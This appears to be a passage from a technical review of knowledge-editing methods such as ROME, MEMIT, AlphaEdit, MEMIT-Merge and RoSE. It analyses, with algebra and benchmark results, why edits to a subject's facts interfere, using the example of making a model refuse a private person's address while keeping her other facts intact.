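Two keys for one subject can differ slightly, for example because different words come before the name. The matrix can then return two different outputs, but only if the weights change a lot. Let both keys have length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The weight change must satisfy $\Delta k_1=r_1$ and $\Delta k_2=r_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

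$$\Delta(k_1-k_2)=r_1-r_2$$

The difference between the keys has length $\sqrt{2-2c}$. If $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight change can stretch any vector, then

$$\|\Delta\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|r_1-r_2\|}{\sqrt{2-2c}}$$

At a cosine of 0.90, the change must be at least 2.2 times as large as the difference between the residuals, and at 0.98 it must be at least 5 times as large.

MEMIT penalises large changes, so it mostly leaves nearly equal keys unseparated. To see how much, suppose that $C$ treats all directions alike and that $s$ is again 2 for each key. MEMIT's formula then splits the request into the average of the two residuals, which both keys receive, and their difference, which distinguishes them. It writes a share $(1+c)/(1.5+c)$ of the average and a share $(1-c)/(1.5-c)$ of the difference. For the residuals (4, 0) and (0, 4), this gives:

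| Cosine between the keys | Smallest change that separates them, relative to $\|r_1-r_2\|$ | Share of the difference MEMIT writes | Output change for the address key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 67% | (2.67, 0) |
| 0.90 | 2.24 | 17% | (1.92, 1.25) |
| 0.98 | 5.00 | 4% | (1.67, 1.52) |
| 1 | impossible | 0% | (1.60, 1.60) |

When two keys have a cosine of 0.98, the result is almost the same as when they are identical. Duan and colleagues found cosines close to 1 for pairs of edits to the same subject in GPT-J.

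A developer could force the separation by requiring exact values, but the result would be fragile. Keys with a cosine of 0.98 are only 0.2 apart. If a different opening sentence moved the address key by 0.2 toward the profession key, the matrix would return the value for the profession. The large weight change would also amplify any part of another subject's key that lies along the direction between the two keys.

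### AlphaEdit's dilemma

For one edit with key $k$ and residual $r$, the formula that Fang and colleagues give for AlphaEdit's update reduces to

$$\Delta P\,k=r\,\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad q=\|Pk\|^2$$

The number $q$ is the squared length of the part of the key that the projection $P$ keeps. If the developer protects the key for the profession question and the null space is exact, then $Pk=0$ for that key. The address question has the same key, so its $q$ is also zero and the developer cannot write the refusal.

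If the key is not protected, $q$ is above zero and AlphaEdit can write the refusal, but the profession question receives the whole change as well. No choice of protected sample avoids this, because one key can have only one value of $q$. Editing both facts together doesn't avoid it either. It changes the output by $(r_1+r_2)\,q/(1+2q)$, which is MEMIT's result with $q$ in place of $s$.

Which problem the developer meets depends partly on which facts the protected sample includes. The sample may largely cover a famous subject's key, but probably not the key of a private person such as Ada.

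Many keys will fall between these two cases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, derive how much of an edit fails when a key only partly overlaps with the protected ones. For a key of length 1 whose cosine with the closest protected key is $c$, the unwritten share of the residual is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1-c^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on keeping the change small, set to 0.1 for a single edit. The unwritten share is 9% when $c=0$, 34% when $c=0.90$ and 72% when $c=0.98$. When $c=1$, the edit fails completely. These figures are probably too low, because the derivation assumes that the closest protected key accounts for all of the overlap, and a combination of many protected keys can cover more of Ada's key than any one of them.

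They tested this on edits chosen for their heavy overlap with protected keys. AlphaEdit's overall score was 11.8% lower on average for the edits with the most overlap than for those with the least. That drop is smaller than the formula might suggest, perhaps because an edit can succeed before the output reaches its full target.

*BetaEdit* (Liu et al.) shows that AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, so a protected key has a small $q$ rather than exactly zero. A little of the refusal can then get through, but the same amount reaches the profession question. AlphaEdit+ deliberately relaxes the projection by letting edits use some of the protected directions, which helps with edits that would otherwise be blocked. For two facts about Ada, however, this only replaces a blocked edit with one that also affects the other fact.

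AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for the keys of earlier edits, so the order of the edits matters less than it does with ROME. Suppose the developer writes the refusal first and the new profession second. According to AlphaEdit+, the unwritten share of the second edit is $(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)$ when the keys are identical and neither overlaps with protected knowledge. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value AlphaEdit+ uses for this case, that share is 55%, compared with 17% when the keys are perpendicular. If the refusal edit had moved the output by exactly (4, 0), the second edit would bring the total to about (2.2, 1.8). This is near the midpoint between the two values, whereas ROME ends at the second.

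### Interference between different subjects

Edits to different subjects also interfere, though usually much less. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula from one edit to a sequence of $n$. The total shift in the output for some other key $k_j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i,\qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

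where $\delta_i$ is the gap that edit $i$ closed at its own key. The coefficient $p$ is the same fraction as in the side effect of a single ROME edit. For two facts about Ada it is 1, so they are an extreme case of a general problem.

Hu and colleagues attribute this interference to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the network has to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. An edit along one of them then slightly affects others.

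The same trade-off appears in memories that store pairs of keys and values in a single matrix, an idea from the 1970s that Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) study in *TANSAR*. Such a memory recalls every value exactly if its keys are perpendicular and of length 1. If the keys overlap, each recalled value also contains some of the others, which is called crosstalk. Abdulla and colleagues prove that $n$ associations can fit in $d$ dimensions with a mean squared crosstalk of $\varepsilon^2$ only if $n\le d(1+\varepsilon^2)$. Storing twice as many associations as there are dimensions therefore makes the crosstalk, on average, at least as strong as the value itself. They also point out that overlap lets a paraphrase retrieve the same fact as the original wording, so removing all overlap between keys would prevent this generalisation.

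To measure superposition, Hu and colleagues took keys for 128 subjects from CounterFact and computed $p$ for every pair, in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to zero, so most pairs of subjects can barely affect each other, but a few were large enough to cause strong interference. Within a model family, values tended to be more concentrated around zero in larger models, which suggests that edits to different subjects interfere less as models grow. Larger models don't help with two facts about Ada, for which $p$ is 1 at any model size.

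Some of the strongest overlaps look surprising. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. In GPT-J it was 1.00, as it was for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these subjects as related, since both men were native Russian speakers, for example. The GPT-J results have a simpler explanation. Its first MLP processes the current token before attention has added information from the rest of the name, so any two subjects that end in the same token have the same key. Both version numbers end in "1" and both surnames in "ovsky". These cases are therefore weak evidence about layers 3 to 8, where MEMIT edits GPT-J and attention has already combined the parts of the name.

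### Why one key cannot be both robust and specific

An edit to Ada's address should hold when the user writes her name differently or pastes a long document before the question. It should also not change the answers to other questions. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang et al., 2025) argues that the keys a model computes internally cannot meet both requirements.

They measure closeness to the edited key $k_*$ with the whitened similarity $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$. Whitening rescales the key space so that every direction is equally common in ordinary text. They then assume, for simplicity, that the edited layer affects the prediction through a single attention layer. For every key $k_s$ that the edit should reach, and every key $k_o$ that it should not, they require

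$$k_s^\top C^{-1}k_*\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\|(w_*-w)^\top W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

$$|k_o^\top C^{-1}k_*|\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_{w'}\|w'-w_*\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

Here $w$ and $w_*$ are the vectors the model uses to score the old and new answers, $w'$ ranges over the vectors for all possible answers, and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention applies to the edited value $v_*$. The three $\epsilon$ terms are leads in the model's raw scores. $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, and $\epsilon_3$ is the right answer's lead over the new answer on an unrelated question.

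The length of $v_*$ appears in both denominators. A developer who lengthens $v_*$ so that the edit still works under an unusual wording therefore lowers the limit on unrelated keys by the same factor. If the keys are in the wrong places, adjusting the strength of the edit cannot satisfy both conditions.

When two facts are both about Ada, the profession question has exactly the edited key, so its similarity to that key is normally higher than that of a reworded address question. An edit strong enough to reach the reworded question will therefore also reach the profession question. In this simplified model, both conditions can hold only if the model's preference for "architect" over a refusal is at least $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. The second condition assumes the worst possible alignment between the vectors, so it is stricter than necessary, and breaking it doesn't prove that the profession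 answer will change.

Yan and colleagues measured how much keys change in LLaMA 2 7B, using 100 CounterFact records and scaling each similarity so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing the subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. These figures are not directly comparable with the raw cosines above, but they suggest that a name's key varies far more with wording and context than between two relations. An edit that still works when the wording and context change will therefore almost certainly fail to distinguish the two relations.

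They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". Single ROME edits had a success rate of 100% on the original prompt, 89.8% with the long added text and 61.0% with rephrased subjects.

Robust Edit Pathway adds a small trained module that adjusts the key before it enters the output matrix. Training pulls the keys for different phrasings of a subject towards the edited key, and a gate leaves most other tokens unchanged. With ROME, success rose from 61.0% to 88.0% on phrasings used in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% on new ones, while locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. However, the module groups keys by subject, so it would pull the keys for more questions about Ada towards one key, whether they concerned her address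 or her profession. A refusal would then generalise better without becoming more specific.

### Where the argument stops

The keys are identical only when the name comes before the relation. In "The home address of Ada Merrin is", attention at "Merrin" can draw on "home address", so the key can contain some information about the relation. Dong and colleagues measured the distance between keys in Qwen2.5 1.5B with 100 relations. For one subject with different relations, the average distance was zero when the name came first and 10.5 when the relation came first, compared with 26.2 for different subjects in the same sentence pattern. The smallest change that separates two keys is inversely proportional to their distance, so separating two relations when the relation comes first takes a change about 2.5 times as large as separating two subjects.

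A developer can use this difference only by including the relation when computing the key. Dong and colleagues do this, treating the key as dependent on the subject and everything before it. Meng and colleagues' published formula for MEMIT puts only random prefixes before the subject, so an edit computed that way has the same key for every relation, regardless of word order.

Users also choose their own wording, and they may name the subject before the relation, as in "What is Ada Merrin's home address?" or a conversation that introduces Ada and later asks where she lives. Even when the relation does reach the hidden state, it may not be easy to use. In *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), unmodified hidden states picked out the right relation for a subject in only 31% of cases in a 16-way test, compared with 86% for an address trained for the purpose.

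A more fundamental limit of the algebra is that it doesn't rule out a single vector that produces a refusal for one question and "teacher" for the other. It shows only that the matrix cannot return two vectors for one key. Even before any edit, later layers extract different answers from the one hidden state at "Merrin".

Suppose that, in the worked example, later layers read only the first entry of the output for questions about the address and only the second for questions about the profession. A change of (4, 4) would then satisfy both edits. MEMIT does not find it because it computes the two target values separately and treats any departure from either as an error. By that measure, (4, 4) is 4 units from each target, no better than making no edit. Some of the conflict therefore comes from how MEMIT sets its targets, and a developer could avoid that part by searching for one value that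 serves both prompts. Dong and colleagues did this for groups of facts about one subject and recovered part of the lost efficacy. A real model is unlikely to separate relations this cleanly, and the more the parts of the output it reads for each relation overlap, the more a shared value has to compromise between the edits.

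## How strong is the interference, and does one shared value remove it?

The algebra predicts that edits to one subject weaken each other, but not how many of the model's answers will go wrong. Two groups measured this in 2025, and a third tested the main repair in 2026. All three wrote several new facts about a subject into a model, such as a new location and a new date. None paired a refusal with an answer, so their figures apply to Ada only indirectly.

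### Several new facts about one subject

Duan and colleagues first tested MEMIT on GPT-J, keeping the total number of CounterFact edits fixed while varying the number per subject from one to three. Efficacy and generalisation fell as the number of edits per subject rose. Locality changed little, as did perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Concentrating the edits on fewer subjects therefore made them work less well but did little further damage to the rest of the model.

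CounterFact can't be used to test this much further, because no subject in it has more than four records. Duan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, S2RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing), from YAGO, a public database of facts. It has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, with at least three per subject and an average of 4.9. The 592 subjects who are people average 9.6. Every record replaces a true fact with a false one. For the film *Double Xposure*, for example, the edits change the location from China to a county in Poland, the year from 2012 to 1910, and the length from 6,300 seconds to 7,200. All three prompts begin with the film's title, so the three edits have the same key.

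The comparison covered six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET compute a key for the subject and a value for the fact. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also uses information from attention when it searches for the value. FT is fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move. MEND trains small networks that turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. KN looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and alters their output weights.

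Duan and colleagues tested each method on two equally large sets of edits, one about a single subject and one in which every edit had a different subject. They scored both sets by the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality, which is low if any of the three is low, and repeated every test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored substantially worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods showed little difference.

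To find out which edits were being lost, Duan and colleagues ran sequences of edits in which the first and last either shared a subject or had different ones. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. They then made two edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and compared the cosine similarity of the edits' keys with the efficacy of the first edit. When both facts were about one subject, the cosine approached 1 and the first edit failed much more often than when the subjects differed. This also happened when MEMIT wrote both facts in a single batch. A batch has no later edit, so the order of writing can't be the whole cause, though Duan and colleagues describe the problem as later edits disturbing earlier ones.

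The scoring probably understates the interference because it follows CounterFact's lenient rule, under which an edit can lose much of its strength and still count as a success.

### Why fine-tuning looked unaffected

Duan and colleagues concluded that only mainstream locate-and-edit methods suffer from this problem, but their evidence that other methods avoid it is weak. As they point out, the methods that showed little difference edited poorly in general. If a method rarely edits any fact successfully, its score has little room to fall when the facts share a subject.

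Dong and colleagues ran a better test. They fine-tuned one layer of four models, first with 100 facts about one person and then with the same facts spread over 100 people. Efficacy in Qwen2.5 1.5B was 0.26 for one person and 0.23 for many, both too low to be informative, and the 7B version was similar. But efficacy in LLaMA 3 8B was 0.67 for one person and 0.73 for many, and in GPT-J it was 0.52 and 0.47. A collapse like MEMIT's would have been obvious in those two models, so fine-tuning seems to avoid most of the interference.

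A plausible reason is that fine-tuning can reduce the error in the final answer by changing the layer's response to any token in the prompt, including the words "home address", whereas ROME and MEMIT use only the last token of the name.

Fine-tuning is still a poor alternative. Its locality was between 0.22 and 0.27 in GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B, so it changed about three-quarters of the answers it should have left alone.

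### A hundred facts about John Smith

For the test set behind those figures, Dong and colleagues collected 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and made two versions of the list. Every fact in the first list is about "John Smith", while each fact in the second has its own name. For example, Dennis W. Sciama is John Smith's doctoral advisor in the first list and Paul Morand's in the second. Since the relations and objects are the same, any difference in the results must come from the names.

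When the facts were about subjects with different names, MEMIT's efficacy hardly changed as the batch grew to 100 facts. When they were all about John Smith, it dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and was below 50% with ten. The table gives efficacy and locality for batches of 100, both for MEMIT and for MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues' proposed repair.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects: efficacy | locality | MEMIT, one subject: efficacy | locality | MEMIT-Merge, one subject: efficacy | locality |
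|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

MEMIT's efficacy of 0.27 to 0.38 is low, and even that may overstate how well it works. PMET scored between 0.23 and 0.26 on John Smith in all four models, and fine-tuning scored about the same in the two Qwen models. Since such different methods scored close to 0.25, a model may be able to get some of that score without any successful editing. Scores for the unedited models would settle this, but the table that Dong and colleagues published doesn't include them.

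They also tested whether the closeness of the keys was responsible for the interference. They edited Qwen2.5 1.5B with batches whose keys were on average about 0, 10 and 25 units apart, and produced the middle distance by putting the relation before the name. Efficacy rose with distance. (They call this a negative correlation, apparently by mistake.) The result agrees with the algebra, but three groups are too few to show the shape of the relationship, and the middle group differs from the first in wording as well as key distance.

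### Why locality looks near perfect

MEMIT has its best locality exactly where its edits fail. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the failure itself, because an update that writes very little disturbs little else. An unedited model would have perfect locality.

That can't be the full explanation, because MEMIT-Merge wrote roughly twice as many of the John Smith facts and its locality was just as high. A second cause follows from the update formula. When 100 edits share one key, the change to each matrix has a single direction in key space, and it affects another subject only to the extent that the subject's key resembles John Smith's. With 100 different keys, the change covers up to 100 directions, and an unrelated fact's key is more likely to overlap with one of them.

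To measure locality, Dong and colleagues ask for the capital city of America, or for the same relation with another person, such as the father of someone called Paul. S2RKE also uses questions about other subjects. Like CounterFact, both tests leave out the edited subject's other facts, so a locality of 1.00 doesn't show whether the edit changed them.

### One value for all relations

Instead of searching for each value separately, MEMIT-Merge groups the edits by subject and searches for one value per group:

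$$v=\arg\min_{v}\sum_{j}-\log P_v\left[o_j\mid s,r_j\right]$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and new object of edit $j$, and $P_v$ is the model's prediction with $v$ in place. Each term is small when the model gives the new answer for that edit, so fitting one fact but not the others lowers the total only a little. The rest of the method is the same as MEMIT. When every edit has a different subject, each group has one member, and the two methods performed almost identically.

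Once all the edits to a subject have the same key and the same value, they no longer pull the matrix in different directions. If the developer enters that pair once for each of $n$ edits, MEMIT's formula moves the output by

$$\frac{ns}{1+ns}$$

of the distance to the shared value, where $s$ is again the quantity $k^\top C^{-1}k$ and not the subject. In the earlier example, where $s=2$ and (4, 4) satisfied both questions, two edits with the shared value move the output to (3.2, 3.2) instead of MEMIT's (1.6, 1.6).

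The conflict remains, and the search for the value now has to resolve it. How well that works depends on whether there is a single vector from which later layers can extract a different answer to each question.

One shared value usually removes the interference when there are only a few facts. In their abstract, Dong and colleagues report that MEMIT-Merge stays above 90% when MEMIT has fallen to around 50%. That comparison applies to batches of about ten facts, by which point MEMIT has dropped below 50%. The table's figures of 0.51 to 0.71 are lower because they come from larger batches. At 100 facts, MEMIT has fallen much further, and MEMIT-Merge has fallen too. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* later supported the higher figure for small batches, reporting that MEMIT-Merge reached 99.2% efficacy with Qwen2.5 7B on S2RKE, where a typical subject has about five facts.

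A single vector can therefore hold a handful of new facts about a subject but not a hundred. MEMIT-Merge is weaker on rephrased prompts. In batches of 100 John Smith facts, its generalisation score was 0.32 to 0.44, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 when each fact had its own subject. The rephrased prompts put the relation before the name, so they changed the key as well as the wording.

### When a statement becomes a question

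Developers usually write edits as unfinished statements, such as "Imo State is located in". Users are more likely to ask where Imo State is, often with instructions about how to answer. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* examines whether edits still work when the prompt changes in this way. The researchers used another language model to rewrite S2RKE facts as questions, added instructions to the questions, and tested on 2,000 of them.

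In one example, they edited a model to place Imo State, which is in Nigeria, in Merthyr Tydfil in Wales, with Metz as its capital and coordinates of 48 degrees north and 17 east. When they asked where the state was, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge answered Poland. Those coordinates are near Bratislava, so the answer may blend several edited facts, although a single example can't establish that.

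They explain such failures with two measurements. The tolerance radius is the length of the largest random vector they could add to an edit's value while the model still gave the new answer reliably, with a threshold of 90%. The activation deviation is the distance by which the edit's contribution to the output moves when the wording changes. An edit should survive rewording if the deviation is smaller than the radius. The averages were as follows:

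| Measurement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance radius, one fact edited alone | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance radius, several facts sharing a value | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Activation deviation with the covariance $C$ | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Activation deviation with $C$ replaced by the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |

Sharing a value thus leaves much less room for error. In both models, the average deviation under the usual formula exceeds the reduced radius. The researchers call the resulting failure deterministic, which is too strong, because MEMIT-Merge still answered about 75% of the instruction-style queries correctly. The radius applies to noise in random directions, while rewording moves the output in particular directions. The radius and the deviation are also both averages over many edits, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of risk.

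The researchers attribute the large radius of a single edit to overfitting, in which the model tends to produce the new content whenever the subject comes up. Such an edit holds up well when a question is reworded, but if its content is a refusal, the refusal could easily appear in answers to other questions about the same subject.

To explain why the radius shrinks, the researchers compared the gradients for different facts about one subject, meaning the directions in which editing each fact would move the shared value. Their conflict score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which gives 0 for the same direction, 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 for opposite ones. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.96 in Qwen2.5 and 0.85 to 0.90 in Llama 3.1. The researchers argue that the shared value must satisfy many perpendicular requirements at once, which leaves only a small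 region where all of them hold. The term "conflict" is a little misleading, because a small step in one of two perpendicular directions neither makes nor undoes progress in the other. This probably explains why MEMIT-Merge can find a workable value for a few facts.

### RoSE, and the case against the covariance

Different wordings of a question produced similar keys, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5, yet the output changed a lot. The second half of their explanation is that the inverse covariance $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences along directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

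Their proof of this doesn't work. If $\delta$ is the difference between the keys for two wordings, the deviation is

$$D=\left\|(V-W_0K)\,K^\top(C+KK^\top)^{-1}\delta\right\|$$

To simplify the expression, they assume that $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is close to zero. But that would make the whole deviation close to zero, which is the opposite of what they set out to show. The measurements don't depend on the proof. Replacing $C$ reduced the deviation in both models, enough to bring it below the radius in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama 3.1, where the deviation was still 2.2 and the radius was 1.7.

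Their repair, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), therefore has two parts. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, so the weight change becomes

$$\Delta W=(V-W_0K)\,K^\top(I+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The method also searches for the shared value with eight wordings of each fact instead of one. At every step, it averages the gradients over each relation's wordings, then combines the relations. This addition widened the tolerance radius in Qwen2.5 from 23.3 to a little over 27, far below the 92.9 of a single edit.

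The table shows efficacy on the instruction-style queries, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 87.3 |

The unedited models already score more than 20%, so the effect of an edit is the increase over that baseline. On Llama 3.1, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add only 12 to 14 points. AlphaEdit's projection helps on one model but not the other. This might be expected, because the method protects other subjects' keys but does not separate two facts about the same subject. Most of the improvement on Llama comes from sharing a value, and RoSE adds another 12 points. RoSE had no advantage on prompts that repeated the edited wording, where its efficacy in Qwen2.5 was 98.9%, compared with 99.2% for MEMIT-Merge. On the instruction-style queries in the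 larger Qwen2.5 14B, RoSE scored 83.2% and MEMIT-Merge scored 75.4%.

Generalisation improved less. On rephrased instruction-style queries, RoSE scored 63.8% and 66.9% in the two smaller models, up from 38.7% and 41.2% before editing. The researchers also edited in facts from long conversations, five to ten at a time, such as where a speaker called Caroline had moved from. RoSE raised the overall score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 11.3 to 21.9 in Qwen2.5 and from 9.4 to 24.5 in Llama 3.1. It was the best of the methods they compared, but recall was still low for facts that the developer had deliberately written into the model.

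Removing $C$ had surprisingly little effect on locality, which stayed within about a point of the unedited models. However, the locality tests cover only other facts, and the RoSE experiments don't test for the damage to mathematics and coding that Kwon and colleagues found. They also involve only a few edits at a time, so they are weak evidence that a developer could omit $C$ in a run of thousands of edits.

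RoSE and MEMIT-Merge both require the developer to edit all the facts about a subject together, because the search fits the shared value only to the facts it includes. Suppose the developer edits Ada's address and profession in March, and she changes employer in June. The June edit has the same key as the March edits, so the search for its value does nothing to preserve the March facts unless the developer includes them again. The researchers accept that this makes RoSE unsuitable for facts that arrive over a long period. In a test of consecutive edits on Llama 3.1, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

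*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists edits with the same subject but different relations as an open difficulty. Among other directions, it recommends choosing the targets of all the edits in a batch together, so that each target takes the others into account. This would extend the idea behind MEMIT-Merge from facts about one subject to any edits whose keys overlap.

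### Subjects that resemble each other

RoSE can drop the covariance $C$ because the keys of different subjects are usually almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen2.5 and 0.11 in Llama 3.1. Similar names are an exception, with a cosine of around 0.5 between "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". After an edit stating that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, the model attributed the iPhone 11 to Musk as well. This also happened with MEMIT-Merge, so keeping the covariance doesn't prevent it.

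Facts that share a relation can also interfere with each other. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, edited LLaMA 3 8B with statements of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]". MEMIT succeeded on 86% of a control set of unrelated facts, but on only 71% of the capitals in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in a mixture of the two languages. AlphaEdit's results were similar. The shared relation may not account for the whole gap, because the control facts came from a different dataset and capitals may be harder to overwrite because models know them so well.

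Yu and colleagues leave the original weights alone and train small modules that adjust hidden states at four layers. Their method removes from each adjustment the part that lies along four directions common to sentences of the same pattern, and it reached 92% on the capitals. It is unlikely to separate two facts about Ada, because the modules are trained to act on the tokens of an edited subject and to do nothing on unrelated prompts. If the address prompt is an edit and the profession prompt is one to leave alone, the modules are trained both to act and to do nothing at "Merrin", where the hidden state is the same for both prompts.

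### A refusal and an answer as one value

The collision also occurs in Ada's case, because it depends only on the key. A refusal for her address and a new answer for her profession make a batch of two edits, and MEMIT's efficacy already dropped sharply at that size for John Smith. Making the edits one after the other would bring back the problem that Duan and colleagues found with first and last edits.

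The success of a shared value may not carry over to refusals. MEMIT-Merge and RoSE studied facts that each had a specific answer and whose gradients were nearly perpendicular. A refusal could behave differently because the same words could answer any question about Ada. Gradient descent might produce the refusal by changing something general in the hidden state at "Merrin", for instance by making it resemble the hidden state for an unknown person. The profession edit would then push against that change, and the conflict score for the two could be well above 1. None of these researchers measured the score for a refusal paired with an answer, although checking it before attempting the edit would take fairly little compute.

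All the facts in these tests were new to the model, whereas it already gives many of the benign facts about Ada correctly. With MEMIT, adding such a fact to the batch only weakens the refusal, as the earlier algebra showed. With a shared value, listing the fact should give it some protection, because it adds a term to the search that becomes large if the model stops answering "architect". Known facts are presumably easier to keep than new ones are to write, so the limit on their number may be higher than it was for John Smith.

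## What happens to benign facts about an edited subject?

In case (a), the developer makes a single edit so that the model refuses to give Ada's address, and expects the model's other knowledge about her to stay intact. The algebra predicts that the edit will damage this knowledge, because the edited matrix receives the same key for every question that begins with her name.

The standard locality test, from CounterFact, is poorly suited to detecting this damage because it only uses prompts about other subjects. Those subjects' keys are usually almost perpendicular to the edited subject's key, so a single edit barely changes the outputs for them.

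Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, showed early on that an edit with good locality can still make a model forget other correct answers to the same question. They added a new answer to questions that already had several, such as which countries have hosted the Winter Olympics. After ROME edits to LLaMA 2 7B, locality was 94.4%, but forgetting of the original answers scored 93.1 out of 100. That score combines how many correct answers fall below the most probable wrong one with how much probability the correct answers lose. Some of the loss comes from ROME's search, which raises only the new answer's probability and so takes probability from the others. When Ma and colleagues added terms to the search to protect the other answers, the score fell to 43.1.

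### How many of a subject's other facts are lost

That study covered several answers to one question, whereas Ada's profession and address are answers to different questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. They define fine-grained irrelevant knowledge as facts that share the edited fact's subject but have a different relation and object, and don't logically depend on the edit. If the edit changes who is president of the United States, the country's capital is such a fact.

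Their benchmark, FINE-KED, has 3,085 edits, each paired with one such fact. The subjects come from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. A language model rated how similar the two relations in each pair are, which sorts the pairs into easy, middle and hard. A head of state and a capital city make a hard pair, while Ada's address and profession would probably make an easy or middle one. Relational locality is the share of the paired facts for which the model's top answer is still correct. The averages, in percent, were:

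| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| ROME with three extra facts | 50.8 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| MEMIT with three extra facts | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

ROME made GPT-J fail on about two-fifths of the facts it had answered correctly before the edit. AlphaEdit did better than ROME in two models and worse in the third. This is consistent with AlphaEdit's guarantee, which cannot cover the edited subject. Dissimilar relations did little to protect these facts. On the easy pairs in LLaMA 3, the score fell from 81.1% to 56.8% with ROME and to 68.1% with AlphaEdit.

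On CounterFact's own locality test, ROME lowered GPT-J's score only from 81.0% to 75.9%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because CounterFact only requires the old answer to be more probable than the new one. But Zhang and colleagues also tested both kinds of fact in one experiment. For each of 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3, they checked one other fact about the same subject and one about something unrelated, and the edits damaged the same-subject facts clearly more.

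Some of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. After an edit to the birthplace of the footballer Christian Atsu, the models were asked for his country of citizenship, which was Ghana. The model edited with ROME answered that it was unknown, and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered Germany. After an edit that made "Angora" Guinea's head of state, the ROME model also named Angora as the capital.

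These figures may understate the risk for Ada. FINE-KED's prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of Mitch McConnell is", so a subject's key can differ between relations. In "Ada Merrin's profession is", the name comes first, so the key is identical to the edited one. The benchmark also replaces facts only with false facts, never with refusals.

For the rows with three extra facts, the developer searches for a value that also preserves three other facts about the subject, a precaution that takes little extra work. In the published example, these are McConnell's spouse, a position he held and his birthplace, while the fact tested is his citizenship. The precaution raised ROME's score by 9 to 11 points in the two larger models, so protecting a few facts seems to help preserve some that the developer didn't list. It made almost no difference in GPT-2 XL.

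### Splitting the subject's hidden state

DiKE, Zhang and colleagues' own method, tries to protect the other facts without a list for each edit. It trains a small module once, on 4,722 facts about 1,784 subjects, which takes two to four hours. The module receives two hidden states, $h_s$ from the last subject token and $h_r$ from the end of the prompt, and produces two vectors:

$$z_r=f(A_1h_s+A_2h_r),\qquad z_u=f(A_3h_s+A_4h_r)$$

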